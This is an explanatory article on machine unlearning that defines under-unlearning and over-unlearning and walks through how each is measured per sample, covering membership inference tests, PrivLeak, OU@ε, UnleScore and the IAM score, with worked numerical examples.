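# Under-unlearning and over-unlearning in machine unlearning, and how each is identified sample by sample

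## What does it mean for a model to forget a training sample?

Machine unlearning removes the influence of chosen training data from a trained model. Cao and Yang named the process in 2015, in *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*, and gave several reasons for wanting it. People may want their private data out of a system. An operator who finds that an attacker planted false examples in the training data needs to undo their effect. Wrong entries also make a system less useful. For example, a colleague of Cao and Yang lent his laptop to a friend who searched for a television show, and the colleague kept getting news about the show on his phone even after he deleted the search record. Companies also have a legal reason to remove data, because Europe's General Data Protection Regulation obliges them to take reasonable steps to erase personal data on request, as Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran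 and colleagues (2019) point out in *Machine Unlearning*.

Removing a photograph's influence from a trained model is harder than deleting the photograph from a database, because the photograph affected the model's parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and those same parameters also depend on every other training image.

### Fitting and generalising

Researchers often train image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, including birds, cats and trucks. For each image, the classifier outputs ten probabilities that add up to 1, and its answer is the class with the highest probability. Its confidence, p, is the probability it gives to the correct class. Training starts from random parameters, then repeatedly runs a small batch of images through the model and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss,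 −log p. The loss on a cat photograph is 2.30 if the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.1, 0.69 if it gives 0.5, and 0.01 if it gives 0.99. Many passes through the training set push the confidence on most training images close to 1.

The same model is usually right about images outside its training set too. *Towards Lifecycle Unlearning Commitment Management* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained classifiers on four datasets and got nearly 100% accuracy on the training samples of each. On held-back test samples, accuracy was 72% for CIFAR-100 (which has a hundred classes), 86% for CINIC-10 (a larger relative of CIFAR-10), 94% for CIFAR-10 and 95% for a set of shopping records. A model that labels a new cat photograph correctly is generalising, which means it applies patterns it learned from other cats. Fitting is the extra match to particular samples that comes only from training on them.

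The mix of the two differs from image to image. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, measure it by leaving a sample out. Their memorisation score for a sample is

Pr[correct label | trained with the sample] − Pr[correct label | trained without it],

where the probabilities run over the randomness of training. Suppose that 99% of models trained with an ordinary picture of a truck label it correctly, and so do 97% of models trained without it. Its score is 0.02. A truck photographed from underneath might get 98% and 20%, which makes 0.78. On ImageNet, a large photograph collection, Feldman and Zhang estimated that about 32% of training images score 0.3 or more, and the high scorers were a mixture of atypical pictures and mislabelled ones.

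Wang and colleagues found a similar spread in confidence when they tested 30,000 training images on 128 models that had not trained on any of them. Average confidence was already 0.9 or higher for 27.5% of the images, and below 0.1 for 20.8%. Wang and colleagues argue that when a model completely forgets an image, its response should rest on generalisation alone. Confidence should therefore fall from near 1 to near 0 for an image in the low-confidence group, but hardly change for one in the high-confidence group, which the model can still label correctly by generalising.

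### The retrained model as the standard

The forget set is the group of training samples whose influence the operator wants to remove, and the retain set is the rest of the training data. The retrained model starts from fresh random parameters and trains on the retain set alone. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) calls this baseline the "gold standard", as is common. The retrained model serves as the standard because it never trained on the forget set and so cannot carry any influence from it.

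Training uses random starting parameters and a random batch order, so two runs on identical data end with different parameters. Bourtoule and colleagues therefore define unlearning in terms of distributions of models. Training on all the data and then unlearning some of it must yield the same distribution as training without that data from the start. Unlearning that meets this condition is called exact. Under this definition, a range of responses to a forgotten image is acceptable, since one retrained model may give it a confidence of 0.6 and another 0.8.

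Retraining is slow. Cao and Yang reported that Zozzle, a detector of malicious JavaScript, needed 26 hours to retrain after the removal of polluted data. Retraining deep networks takes so much computation that it typically serves only as a benchmark for other methods, according to *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* (2026). The operator also can't simply subtract a photograph's contribution, because every update in training starts from the parameters that earlier updates produced. A photograph in the first batch therefore indirectly affects all later steps, including those that use other images.

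Bourtoule and colleagues developed an exact method that takes less computation than full retraining. They split the training data into shards, train a separate model on each, and combine the models' answers, for instance by majority vote. To forget a sample, the operator retrains only the model whose shard contained it. With 20 shards, each divided into slices with saved checkpoints, this was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining on shopping records and 2.45 times as fast on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet it was only 1.36 times as fast and accuracy fell by 19.45 points, although starting from a pre-trained model reduced the loss to about two. The operator has to set up the shards before training begins, so the method can't be applied to a model already trained without it.

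Approximate unlearning starts from the existing model and changes its parameters so that it resembles the retrained model. There are three main approaches:

- Fine-tuning on the retain set continues ordinary training without the forget set, in the hope that the influence of the missing samples fades as the parameters move.
- Gradient ascent on the forget set runs training in reverse, shifting the parameters in the direction that raises the loss on those samples.
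- Damping or perturbing selected parameters means estimating which ones matter most to the forget set, then shrinking them or adding noise to them.

Researchers also combine and modify these methods. *Forget or Fine-tune?* (2026) includes random labelling, which gives each forget-set sample a randomly drawn label and trains on it along with the retain set. It also includes a method that uses gradients to choose which parameters to update to raise the loss on the forget set and which to tune on the retain set. In *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) classify ascent and fine-tuning as heuristics without formal guarantees. Certified methods bound how far the unlearned model's distribution can be from that of a model trained only on the retain set, but most of them assume a mathematically simpler loss than a deep network has. Because heuristics have no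 such guarantee, anyone who uses one on a neural network has to test the result.

### Guessing membership from a model's outputs

The usual test of forgetting is the membership inference attack, which comes from privacy research and predicts from a model's outputs whether a given sample was in its training data. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, based their attack on the observation that models often respond differently to data they were trained on. They tested it on models they had trained on retail transactions, and its median accuracy was 94% for models trained through Google's commercial service and 74% for those trained through Amazon's, compared with 50% for random guessing.

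Shokri and colleagues introduced shadow models, which the tester trains on other data of the same kind to learn how a model's responses to training samples differ from its responses to other samples. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, refined the method by working on one image at a time. They train many models, half with the image and half without, and record each model's confidence on it. Their attack, LiRA, computes which of the two resulting distributions better explains the confidence of the model under test. In a version that needs less compute, the tester trains only the models without the image and checks whether the tested model's confidence is unusually high by comparison. For unlearning, the models without the image can stand in for the retrained model.

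An invented example shows how researchers grade such tests. Suppose a tester runs a retrained model on eight images. The model's confidence is 0.99, 0.97, 0.90 and 0.60 on the four images from the retain set, and 0.95, 0.70, 0.40 and 0.10 on the four from the forget set. The test labels an image "trained on" if the confidence exceeds a threshold. The true positive rate is the share of retained images that the test correctly labels "trained on", and the false positive rate is the share of forgotten images that it wrongly labels "trained on".

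| Threshold | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 2 of 4 (50%) | 0 of 4 (0%) |
| 0.80 | 3 of 4 (75%) | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| 0.50 | 4 of 4 (100%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |

Lowering the threshold correctly identifies more retained images but also misclassifies more forgotten ones as retained. Plotting the two rates against each other for every threshold gives the ROC curve, and the area under it, the AUC, summarizes the test in one number. The AUC is also the chance that the test ranks a random retained image above a random forgotten one. Here there are 16 such pairs, and the retained image has the higher confidence in 13 of them, so the AUC is 13/16, or about 81%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

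The forgotten image at 0.95 is the main difficulty in this example, and real models produce many like it. Carlini and colleagues tested the simplest attack, a single threshold on the loss, on a CIFAR-10 model with 92% test accuracy. The attack was right 60% of the time overall. Among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where it should have been most reliable at identifying training images, it was right only 48% of the time. Among the 1% with the highest loss, it correctly classified every image as absent from training. Low confidence is therefore good evidence that an image was absent from training, while high confidence may come from generalisation. To see how much images differ, the same researchers trained 1,024 models on random parts of CIFAR-10 and plotted the losses on four chosen images. Some had a low loss even when left out of training, and some kept a fairly high loss even when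 included, so no single threshold works for every image.

How well a membership inference test can work also depends on the model. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports that LiRA's success closely follows the ratio of test loss to training loss. When a model does almost as well on new data as on its training data, training on a sample leaves little for a test to detect.

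### Why average accuracy does not settle the matter

A model can correctly classify samples it never trained on, so unlearning should not always lower accuracy on the forget set to near zero. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, models retrained without a random batch of 500 samples classified those samples about as accurately as test data. For CIFAR-10 that is around 94%, or 470 of the 500 images. The retrained model's accuracy is the target, and an unlearning method that brings accuracy on such a batch down to zero has far overshot it. The target also depends on what is in the forget set. When Wang and colleagues removed a whole class, the retrained model got every image of it wrong because it had no examples from which to learn the label.

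Matching the retrained model's accuracy is a better goal, but still a weak one. Suppose the retrained model mislabels 30 unusual pictures among the 500. An approximate method might produce a model that still labels those 30 correctly, because it still fits them, but mislabels 30 ordinary pictures that the retrained model gets right. Both models score 94%, yet they disagree on 60 pictures. Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025) make this objection in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* to much of the field, which often compares unlearned and retrained models by accuracy alone. Accuracy also ignores confidence. If retrained models give a picture's correct label a probability of 0.6 and the unlearned model gives it 0.999, both answers count as correct.

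Average accuracy on membership tests can also hide how exposed individual people are. Carlini and colleagues compare two hypothetical attacks. One identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else, while the other is right 50.05% of the time for any person. Both have the same average accuracy, but for the people in that 0.1%, the first is a complete loss of privacy and the second is practically harmless.

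Cao and Yang had already judged unlearning by agreement with a retrained system rather than by accuracy. They called unlearning complete if the unlearned and retrained systems give the same prediction for every possible input, and they measured completeness as the percentage of test inputs on which the two agree. If both systems make the same mistake, the score does not drop. Since a randomised learning algorithm can produce several different retrained systems, the unlearned system only needs to agree with any one of them.

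Cao and Yang's own method applies to algorithms that depend on the training data only through a small number of sums. A simple spam filter, for example, may need only counts of how many spam and non-spam messages contain each word, and the operator makes it forget a message by subtracting that message from the counts. With this method, Zozzle could forget a sample in just under a second. Three of the four systems they tested reached a completeness of 100%. They applied existing unlearning techniques to the fourth, a filter for spam on social networks, and it reached 99.4%.

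A deep network has no such short list of sums to correct, and this kind of percentage is an incomplete measure of approximate unlearning. At 99.4%, 60 of 10,000 test inputs get a different prediction, but the percentage doesn't show which training samples are responsible. Wang and colleagues, including Yinzhi Cao, criticise the earlier measure for this and redefine completeness for each training sample as the extent to which the model's response to that sample has shifted from fitting to generalisation. A tester can then check whether an image that should be gone still has some influence, or whether one that should have stayed has lost some of its fit.

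## What are under-unlearning and over-unlearning, and why is each an error?

Wang and colleagues describe the state of each training sample by a membership score, s, between 0 and 1. A score of 1 means that the model's response to the sample is still fully fitted, and a score of 0 means that the response rests on generalisation alone. One minus the score is the sample's unlearning completeness. Each sample also has a bit, b, which is 0 in the forget set and 1 in the retain set. After perfect unlearning every sample's score would equal its bit, and there are two ways to miss that target:

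- Under-unlearning occurs on a forget-set sample (b = 0) if s > 0. The sample still influences the model.
- Over-unlearning occurs on a retain-set sample (b = 1) if s < 1. Unlearning has suppressed the model's behaviour on a sample that should have stayed.

Suppose a woman asks an operator to remove her cat photographs from an image classifier. Under-unlearning has occurred if one of them still has a score of 0.4 afterwards, and over-unlearning has occurred if the score of a stranger's cat photograph drops from 1 to 0.7.

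Both definitions refer to the true score, which even the operator can't observe. A tester has to estimate it, and in practice flags a forget-set sample only if the estimate is above a threshold near 0, and a retain-set sample only if the estimate is below a threshold near 1.

### Both errors in one model

The two errors concern different samples, so both can occur in the same model. In *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, Dolgova and Stich (2026) used approximate methods to remove half of the couch images from a CIFAR-100 classifier, and compared each result with a model retrained without those images. The retrained model correctly labelled 99.7% of the retained couches and 47.4% of the deleted ones. The model unlearned by gradient ascent correctly labelled far fewer of the retained couches (66.6%) but far more of the deleted ones (68.6%).

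Across all hundred classes, accuracy on the retained images was only 1.3 percentage points lower than the retrained model's, so the damage would have been hard to see in the usual overall figure.

### The case against residual influence

The legal case rests on Article 17 of the GDPR, or *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). It gives people the right to have an organisation erase their personal data "without undue delay", but only on certain grounds. Spain's tax agency, the Agencia Tributaria, lists these in *Right of deletion*, including that the organisation no longer needs the data for its original purpose, or that the person withdraws consent and no other legal basis remains. Ireland's Data Protection Commission describes exceptions in *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)*, including for freedom of expression, public health, scientific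 research and legal claims.

Article 17 does not address a model's parameters or set a limit on residual influence, so a membership score of 0.1 does not by itself prove a breach. But an operator who answers a valid request by unlearning promises that the model no longer depends on the person's data, and breaks that promise by under-unlearning.

It can also leak private information. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for unlearning in language models, gives the example of a patient whose records an operator removes from a diagnostic model. If a membership test still detects that the model trained on the records, an outsider can link the patient to the disease.

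A model can answer correctly on a forgotten sample because it generalises, so a correct answer does not show under-unlearning. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) point out in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* that if the model would have handled all the forgotten samples equally well without training on them, the best response to the request may even be to leave the model as it is. The membership score is also hard to interpret for such samples, because the two ends of its scale almost coincide. For example, a truck photograph might get a confidence of 0.98 from a model trained on it and 0.97 from one that was not.

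### The case against suppression

Over-unlearning worsens a model's performance on data that nobody asked to remove. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Machine Unlearning via Null Space Calibration* that unlearning changes weights that the remaining samples also depend on, so the model partly forgets those samples too. Wang and colleagues warn that the effect on performance can be unpredictable, even when no attacker is involved.

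*PrivUn* (2026) reports similar side effects in the removal of personal information. As the researchers enlarged the forget set, the model's recall of related data declined, and the decline did not follow obvious links such as social networks. *PrivUn* concludes that a model fundamentally cannot forget selected data while preserving related information, which seems too strong as a general claim. Dolgova and Stich's method left accuracy on the retained couches about two points below the retrained model's, and accuracy on the deleted couches about six points above it. Both errors remained, but they were far smaller than with gradient ascent.

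The same drop in confidence can be trivial for one retained sample and serious for another. If the confidence on an ordinary photograph falls from 0.999 to 0.95, the model still labels it correctly, and the person who supplied it may even gain some privacy. But the model may label an atypical photograph correctly only because it trained on that photograph, in which case losing the fit means losing the correct label. Triantafillou and colleagues also cite theoretical work which argues that some memorisation is necessary for learning.

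### Why a test has to count both errors

A useless method can get a perfect score on an evaluation that counts only one of the errors. Leaving the model unchanged avoids all over-unlearning, because every retained sample is fitted as well as before. Wrecking the model, for example by making it give every class the same probability for every image, avoids all under-unlearning, because it removes all fit to the forget set.

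Lee and colleagues found both extremes. They fine-tuned LLaMA-2 7B, a language model, on BBC news articles and applied eight unlearning methods to some of the articles. One method, task vectors, trains the model further on the forget set, records how the parameters change, and moves the original parameters in the opposite direction. The scores below measure the overlap between the model's output and the correct text, where 100 is a perfect match.

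| Model | Word-for-word recall of forget set | Answers about forget set | Answers about retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 |
| Retrained | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 |
| Task vectors | 57.2 | 66.2 | 55.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Task vectors did better than retraining when judged only by the retain set, although they had removed almost nothing. Gradient ascent had a perfect result on the forget set, but it left the model unable to answer questions about anything in the test. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) describes this kind of collapse, in which the model ignores the entire prompt and produces nonsense, such as a row of dots. It typically happens when unlearning runs for too long or without any term that limits the side effects.

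Wang and colleagues combine the two errors in one number, a weighted binary cross-entropy over all n training samples:

BCE = −(1/n) Σ [w b log s + (1 − b) log(1 − s)].

The first term applies only to retained samples and grows as the score s falls below 1. The second applies only to forgotten samples and grows as s rises above 0. Leaving the model unchanged keeps the forgotten samples at s = 1, where log(1 − s) makes the penalty infinite. Damaging the model so badly that the retained samples fall to s = 0 also makes the penalty infinite, through log s. The weight w corrects for the difference in size between the two sets, since a forget set may hold only 500 of 50,000 samples. The true scores are unknown, so a tester has to use estimates.

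The AUC would not serve this purpose because it depends only on the order of the scores. If every retained sample had a score of 0.5 and every forgotten one 0.4, the AUC would be 100%, even though every sample had an error.

### Three uses of "over-unlearning"

Researchers use the term "over-unlearning" in different ways. Chen and colleagues use it much as Wang and colleagues do, for harm to the remaining data, but they measure that harm as a loss of performance on those data as a whole. Ha, Park and Yoon (2026), in *Unlearning's Blind Spots*, look for damage near the removed class. Lee and colleagues use the term when unlearning has made the model's loss on the forget set abnormally high. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FaLW*, call an excessive drop in confidence on a forgotten sample "over-forgetting", which distinguishes it from harm to retained samples.

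| Meaning | Samples tested | Standard of comparison | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppression of retained data | Retain set, or test data from the remaining classes | Full fit, or the original model | Wang and colleagues; Chen and colleagues |
| Damage near the forget class | Slightly altered forget-set images | Original model, with the forget class taken out | Ha and colleagues |
| Over-forgetting | Forget set | Retrained model | Lee and colleagues; Yu and colleagues |

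The standards differ even within the first row. Chen and colleagues restrict unlearning to parameter changes that barely affect the outputs on the remaining samples, and they argue mathematically that the average loss on those samples then stays about the same as in the original model. An average can stay the same while individual samples are over-unlearned, so this result does not rule that out.

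The measure that Ha and colleagues propose, OU@ε, applies to the removal of whole classes. It works as follows:

1. Take a forget-set image and alter its pixels by a small amount, at most ε, chosen to raise the original model's loss. This moves the image towards the boundary with another class, or across it.
2. Run the original model on the altered image, set the probability of the forgotten class to 0, and rescale the other probabilities so that they add up to 1.
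3. Run the unlearned model on the same altered image.
4. Compute how far apart the two sets of probabilities are, and average the result over many altered images.

In symbols,

OU@ε = E[ D( p̃(x′; original) ‖ p(x′; unlearned) ) ],

where x′ is an altered image, p̃ stands for the rescaled probabilities, and D is a divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Suppose the operator has removed the class "cat", and the original model gives an altered cat image 0.40 for cat, 0.45 for dog and 0.15 for deer. Rescaling gives 0.75 for dog and 0.25 for deer. If the unlearned model gives the same two values, the divergence is 0. If it reverses them, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common choice for D, is 0.75 ln 3 + 0.25 ln(1/3), or about 0.55.

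A tester can compute OU@ε without any retained data, which helps when the training set is no longer available. The tester instead uses altered forget-set images as a proxy for the region where retained samples are most at risk, so a high OU@ε can't show which retained samples were harmed. Ha and colleagues also checked the retained samples closest to the forget class and found that many methods lowered accuracy more there than on the retain set overall.

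### Why over-forgetting can reveal a deletion

If retrained models give a forgotten image a confidence of 0.6, an unlearned model that gives it 0.05 has forgotten too much. Yu and colleagues call it over-forgetting when the unlearned model's confidence is below the retrained model's by more than a small tolerance. They argue that this is common when a method uses only the forget set, because the operator then cannot tell when to stop.

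Over-unlearning can reveal the deletion. For example, models that never trained on one ordinary truck photograph give it a confidence of about 0.97. If an unlearned model gives it 0.001, it is not behaving like those models. An attacker who knows the usual value can infer that someone deliberately pushed the confidence down, and therefore that the photograph was once in the training data. For the patient, abnormally poor performance on the deleted records could expose the link to the disease, just as a leftover fit to them could.

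The attacker needs to know how models normally respond to unseen samples of that kind. The sample must also be one that models handle well without having trained on it. If they already give an image a confidence of 0.02, the attacker learns little from a very low value.

The membership score of Wang and colleagues cannot detect over-unlearning. It ranges from 0, for pure generalisation, up to full fit, so the truck photograph at 0.001 would pass as completely unlearned.

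Lee and colleagues had addressed the problem for language models in 2024 with a signed score for privacy leakage. They apply a membership test called Min-K% Prob, which looks at the least probable words in a text, to forgotten articles and to articles that the model never saw. The AUC in their setup is the chance that a forgotten article looks less familiar to the model than an unseen one. The score is then

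PrivLeak = (AUC of unlearned model − AUC of retrained model) / AUC of retrained model.

On the news articles, the retrained model's AUC was 0.47, close to chance. The original model's AUC was almost 0 because the articles it had trained on nearly always looked more familiar to it than unseen ones. Its PrivLeak was −99.8%. An unlearned model with an AUC of 0.97 would score (0.97 − 0.47)/0.47, or about +106%. A large negative value therefore means under-unlearning, and a large positive value means over-unlearning. Lee and colleagues depart from this rule once, labeling a method that scored +109.6% as under-unlearning.

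Most of the eight methods scored far above or far below zero on the news articles. *GROM* (2026), a newer method that edits the model in a single step, reached −3.8%, while two older methods stayed above +100%. Small differences in score may mean little, though. *EvoMU* (2026) cautions that Min-K% Prob can vary a lot with the random choice of texts.

PrivLeak also can't replace a score for each sample. If half of the forgotten articles looked more familiar than every unseen article and the other half looked less familiar, the AUC would be 0.5 and PrivLeak would be close to zero, even though unlearning had failed on every article. The sign is also unreliable for models that unlearning has ruined. Gradient ascent destroyed all the knowledge that Lee and colleagues tested, on both the news articles and the Harry Potter books. Yet its PrivLeak was +5.2% on the news, just outside the range they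 accept, and −25.0% on the books, which counts as under-unlearning under the rule.

### Is every score below 1 an error?

Any retained sample with a score below 1 counts as over-unlearned. But retraining also changes a model's behaviour on retained samples, because the retrained model starts from different random parameters and lacks whatever the forget set contributed to the original model's handling of other samples.

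Triantafillou and colleagues describe that contribution with a quantity called cross-influence. For the influence of sample i on sample j, it is

Pr[correct label on j | trained with i] − Pr[correct label on j | trained without i].

This has the same form as Feldman and Zhang's memorisation score, except that the sample left out of training is not the sample tested. If the value is high, deleting i makes the model worse on j even when the operator deletes i perfectly, by retraining. The effect on correct labels should be largest for samples outside the training set, because the retrained model can fit the retained ones again. In the couch experiment, the retrained model correctly labelled 99.7% of the retained couches but only 49.6% of the couches in the test set. So if an unlearned model mislabels a retained image, there is rarely any doubt that unlearning caused the error. The cause is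 harder to determine when the model still labels the image correctly but fits it less well.

Membership scores detect such losses. Wang and colleagues estimated scores for models retrained without one class, and the retained samples averaged only 0.81 on CIFAR-100 and 0.72 on CINIC-10. Under the absolute reading of the definition, many of these samples would count as over-unlearned, even though the models never went through approximate unlearning.

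Some of this may be error in the estimates. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on news articles, leaving out the forget set, the left-out articles still had an average estimated score of 0.33. Their true score should be 0, because the model had not trained on them, so the estimates must have been too high. Retained samples have no such check. An estimate of 0.81 may be too low, or the retrained model may fit the sample less closely than the original did. The definition of under-unlearning is therefore more secure, because its zero point is the response of a model that never trained on the sample, which is also what retraining is meant to produce. The definition of over-unlearning uses full fit as its standard, and retraining need not reproduce that fit on every sample.

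The alternative is to define the error relative to the retrained model. A retained sample then counts as over-unlearned only if

s(unlearned) < s(retrained) − τ,

where τ is a small tolerance. Suppose a retained image has a score of 0.80 after retraining and τ is 0.1. A score of 0.75 after approximate unlearning is an error on the absolute reading but not on the relative one, while a score of 0.40 is an error on both. Dolgova and Stich take the relative view, using predictions instead of membership scores. They reserve the term "collateral forgetting" for damage that retraining would have avoided, and measure it partly by subtracting the unlearned model's confidence from the retrained model's.

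The relative definition is the fairer test of an unlearning method because it excludes changes that any deletion would cause. However, it requires a retrained model, which approximate unlearning is supposed to make unnecessary. One retrained model may not be enough, since two can differ on the same sample. Wang and colleagues keep the absolute definition but check their practical thresholds against retrained models.

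The right standard also depends on what the operator wants to remove. Triantafillou and colleagues distinguish removing the influence of particular samples, which they call untraining, from removing a whole concept or behaviour, for which they reserve the word unlearning. In the second case, the standard is a model trained without any examples of the concept, even those outside the forget set. A model that gets worse at recognising other people's cats has over-unlearned if the aim was to delete one woman's cat photographs, but the same change is a success if the aim was to remove all knowledge of cats. For this reason, Ha and colleagues, who remove whole classes, consider retraining only partly suitable as a standard and compare with the original model instead.

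## How is one sample's score estimated?

After unlearning a photograph, an operator can measure the model's confidence on it but cannot determine the membership score from that number alone. Suppose the confidence is 0.90. If models that never trained on the photograph also give it about 0.90, the unlearned model's confidence comes from generalisation alone and the true score is 0. If such models give it 0.10, and the original model (trained on all the data, before unlearning) gave it 0.91, almost all of the fit remains and the true score is close to 1.

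To place the photograph between 0 and 1, the operator has to know both reference points. The operator can get the fitted one by running the original model. The other requires a model that never trained on the photograph, and the purpose of approximate unlearning is to avoid training such a model. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their own measure of forgetting has the same limit. It is the gap between a sample's current confidence and its target, so it works only if the tester knows the target.

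The operator has to estimate the score from the model's outputs, because inspecting the parameters does not help either. Wang and colleagues point out that researchers do not understand well how a parameter change affects the response to any one sample.

### Why ordinary membership inference falls short

Researchers commonly check unlearning with membership inference attacks, which compute a number for each sample from a model's outputs. Wang and colleagues consider these attacks unsuitable for three reasons.

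A membership inference attack tests whether a sample was in the training data. This yes-or-no test suits exact unlearning, but approximate unlearning can leave a sample anywhere in between. LiRA, for example, outputs a ratio of two likelihoods. A ratio of 3,000 is stronger evidence of training than a ratio of 3, but neither measures how much of the model's fit to the sample remains. Attack designers also have a different goal from an operator checking a deletion, who needs a usable score for every sample. Carlini and colleagues recommend judging an attack by how many training samples it identifies at a low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%. An attack can do well on this measure while revealing nothing about most samples.

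Attacks also tend to mistake easy unseen samples for training samples if their shadow models are never trained on the sample being tested. Offline LiRA works this way. It converts each confidence p to a logit, log(p/(1 − p)), fits a normal distribution to the shadow models' logits, and scores the sample by the fraction of that distribution below the tested model's logit. Suppose the shadow models' logits for an ordinary truck photograph average 3.48, a confidence of 0.97, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A model retrained without the photograph that gives it a confidence of 0.985 has a logit of 4.18 and a score of 0.92, which suggests membership. But if the original model, which was trained on the photograph, gave it 0.9999, a logit of 9.21, then the retrained model's logit is much closer to the shadow models' average than to the original model's logit. Offline LiRA can't detect this because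 none of its shadow models were trained on the photograph.

Online attacks also train shadow models on the sample, which takes a lot of compute. In the experiments of Carlini and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 model took six minutes to train and the full attack used 256 of them, which would take almost 26 hours one after another. Wang and colleagues object that the compute needed grows with every new query, which is true when samples arrive one at a time. But an operator knows the whole training set in advance, and can use the same 256 models for all samples by putting each sample into half of the training sets, as Carlini and colleagues describe. The stronger objection is that retraining the model without the forget set takes only one training run, so nobody would use 256 runs to check whether a faster substitute had worked.

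### UnleScore, an attempt without shadow models

In an earlier version of their work, from 2024, Wang and colleagues proposed UnleScore, a two-part score that needs no shadow models. To compute it, the tester runs the original and the unlearned model on a set of samples that neither was trained on, and uses these as a reference for the sample under test.

L-Diff compares the sample with the unseen data in each model separately. Let h be the probability that an unseen sample gets a higher confidence than the tested one. Successful unlearning should raise h, and

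L-Diff = (1 + h(unlearned) − h(original)) / 2.

D-Liks is the probability that confidence on an unseen sample would have fallen by less between the two models than confidence on this sample did. The tester computes it once with logits and once with plain confidences, then averages the two results. UnleScore is the mean of L-Diff and D-Liks. Its scale is the reverse of the membership score's, so a value near 1 means the model has forgotten the sample.

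If unlearning leaves the model's confidence unchanged on both a sample and the unseen data, both halves of UnleScore come to about 0.5. The score can therefore miss that an easy sample has been forgotten. A model can completely forget an ordinary truck photograph while its confidence falls only from 0.98 to 0.97, and UnleScore would stay near 0.5, as it would for a retained photograph. The method compares the photograph with unseen data in general and does not estimate how a model would respond to that photograph if it had never trained on it.

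### Placing the response between two models

Interpolated Approximate Measurement (IAM), published by Wang and colleagues in 2025, estimates a sample's score with the help of a shadow model. The tester needs the sample's correct label and the confidence that three models assign to it: a shadow model that never trained on the sample, the original model that fitted it, and the unlearned model. IAM interpolates between the shadow model's response and the original model's response, then estimates where the unlearned model's response falls between them.

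IAM first converts each confidence p into a response,

r = −log(−log p),

with natural logarithms. Since −log p is the loss, r rises by about 2.3 each time the loss falls to a tenth. Confidences of 0.90, 0.99 and 0.999 look similar as probabilities, but their responses are 2.25, 4.60 and 6.91. This helps with easy samples, where the confidences of models that trained on the sample and models that did not are both close to 1.

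Next, IAM divides the path into m levels. The response at level i is

r_i = [(m − i)/(m − 1)] r(shadow) + [(i − 1)/(m − 1)] r(original).

With m = 5, level 1 is the shadow model's response, level 5 is the original model's, and the other three are equally spaced between them. IAM interpolates only the responses and builds no intermediate models, so extra levels require no extra training. Wang and colleagues used 100 levels.

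The path depends on the assumption that a model's response moves steadily in one direction as the model goes from generalising to fitting. Wang and colleagues support this with textbook evidence that training loss keeps falling as a model overfits. But that evidence is about learning, and an unlearning method such as gradient ascent does not have to take the response back through the same values. For example, it can push the confidence so far below the shadow model's that the response is no longer on the path.

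Different shadow models respond differently to the same sample, so each level has a spread of responses around its mean. IAM describes the spread with a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail towards high values. The tester needs only the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of the responses at a level to compute the two parameters of the curve:

β = σ√6/π and α = μ − 0.5772β.

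The probability that the unlearned model's response, r′, exceeds a random response from level i is then

q_i = exp(−exp(−(r′ − α_i)/β_i)).

A response well above the level gives a q near 1, and one well below it gives a q near 0. IAM leaves out level m, where every path ends at the same original response and there is no spread. The score is an average of the other probabilities, weighted by level:

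Score = (1·q_1 + 2·q_2 + … + (m − 1)·q_(m−1)) / (1 + 2 + … + (m − 1)).

The weights reduce the influence of the lowest levels. A model that has completely forgotten a sample responds like a random shadow model, so its response has roughly an even chance of exceeding a typical level 1 response. In a plain average, this would count as partial evidence of remaining fit.

### A worked example

In this hypothetical example, a shadow model gives an unusual photograph a confidence of 0.60, and the original model gives it 0.99. The tester uses five levels and assumes a standard deviation of 1 at each. The unlearned model gives the photograph 0.90.

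The responses are 0.672 for the shadow model, 4.600 for the original model and 2.250 for the unlearned model. Each level is (4.600 − 0.672)/4 = 0.982 above the previous one. With a standard deviation of 1, β is 0.780 and α is 0.5772 × 0.780 = 0.450 below the mean at every level.

At level 1, α is 0.672 − 0.450 = 0.222. The unlearned model's response is (2.250 − 0.222)/0.780 = 2.60 units above that, so q is exp(−exp(−2.60)) = exp(−0.074) = 0.929. The other levels work in the same way:

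| Level (weight) | Mean response | q | Weight × q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.672 | 0.929 | 0.929 |
| 2 | 1.654 | 0.770 | 1.540 |
| 3 | 2.636 | 0.398 | 1.195 |
| 4 | 3.618 | 0.039 | 0.156 |

The products add up to 3.82 and the weights to 10, so the score is 0.38. If the unlearned model had given the photograph 0.60, like the shadow model, the score would be 0.085. If it had given 0.99, like the original model, the score would be 0.92.

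At level 1 alone, q is 0.57 for a confidence of 0.60, 0.93 for 0.90 and 0.996 for 0.99, so the model that had lost much of its fit (0.90) would look almost the same as the one that had lost none (0.99). The higher levels make the score sensitive to partial forgetting. With only two levels, IAM reduces to the level 1 comparison, and Wang and colleagues note that it then matches offline LiRA apart from the choice of curve.

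There is no natural unit of fit, so the value of 0.38 does not mean that exactly 38% of the fit remains. For example, a confidence of 0.90 is 77% of the way from 0.60 to 0.99, but 81% of the way when measured by loss and only 40% on IAM's response scale. The definition of the membership score fixes the two ends of the scale but gives no formula for the points between them. A tester can therefore rely more on the order of two scores than on the exact distance between them.

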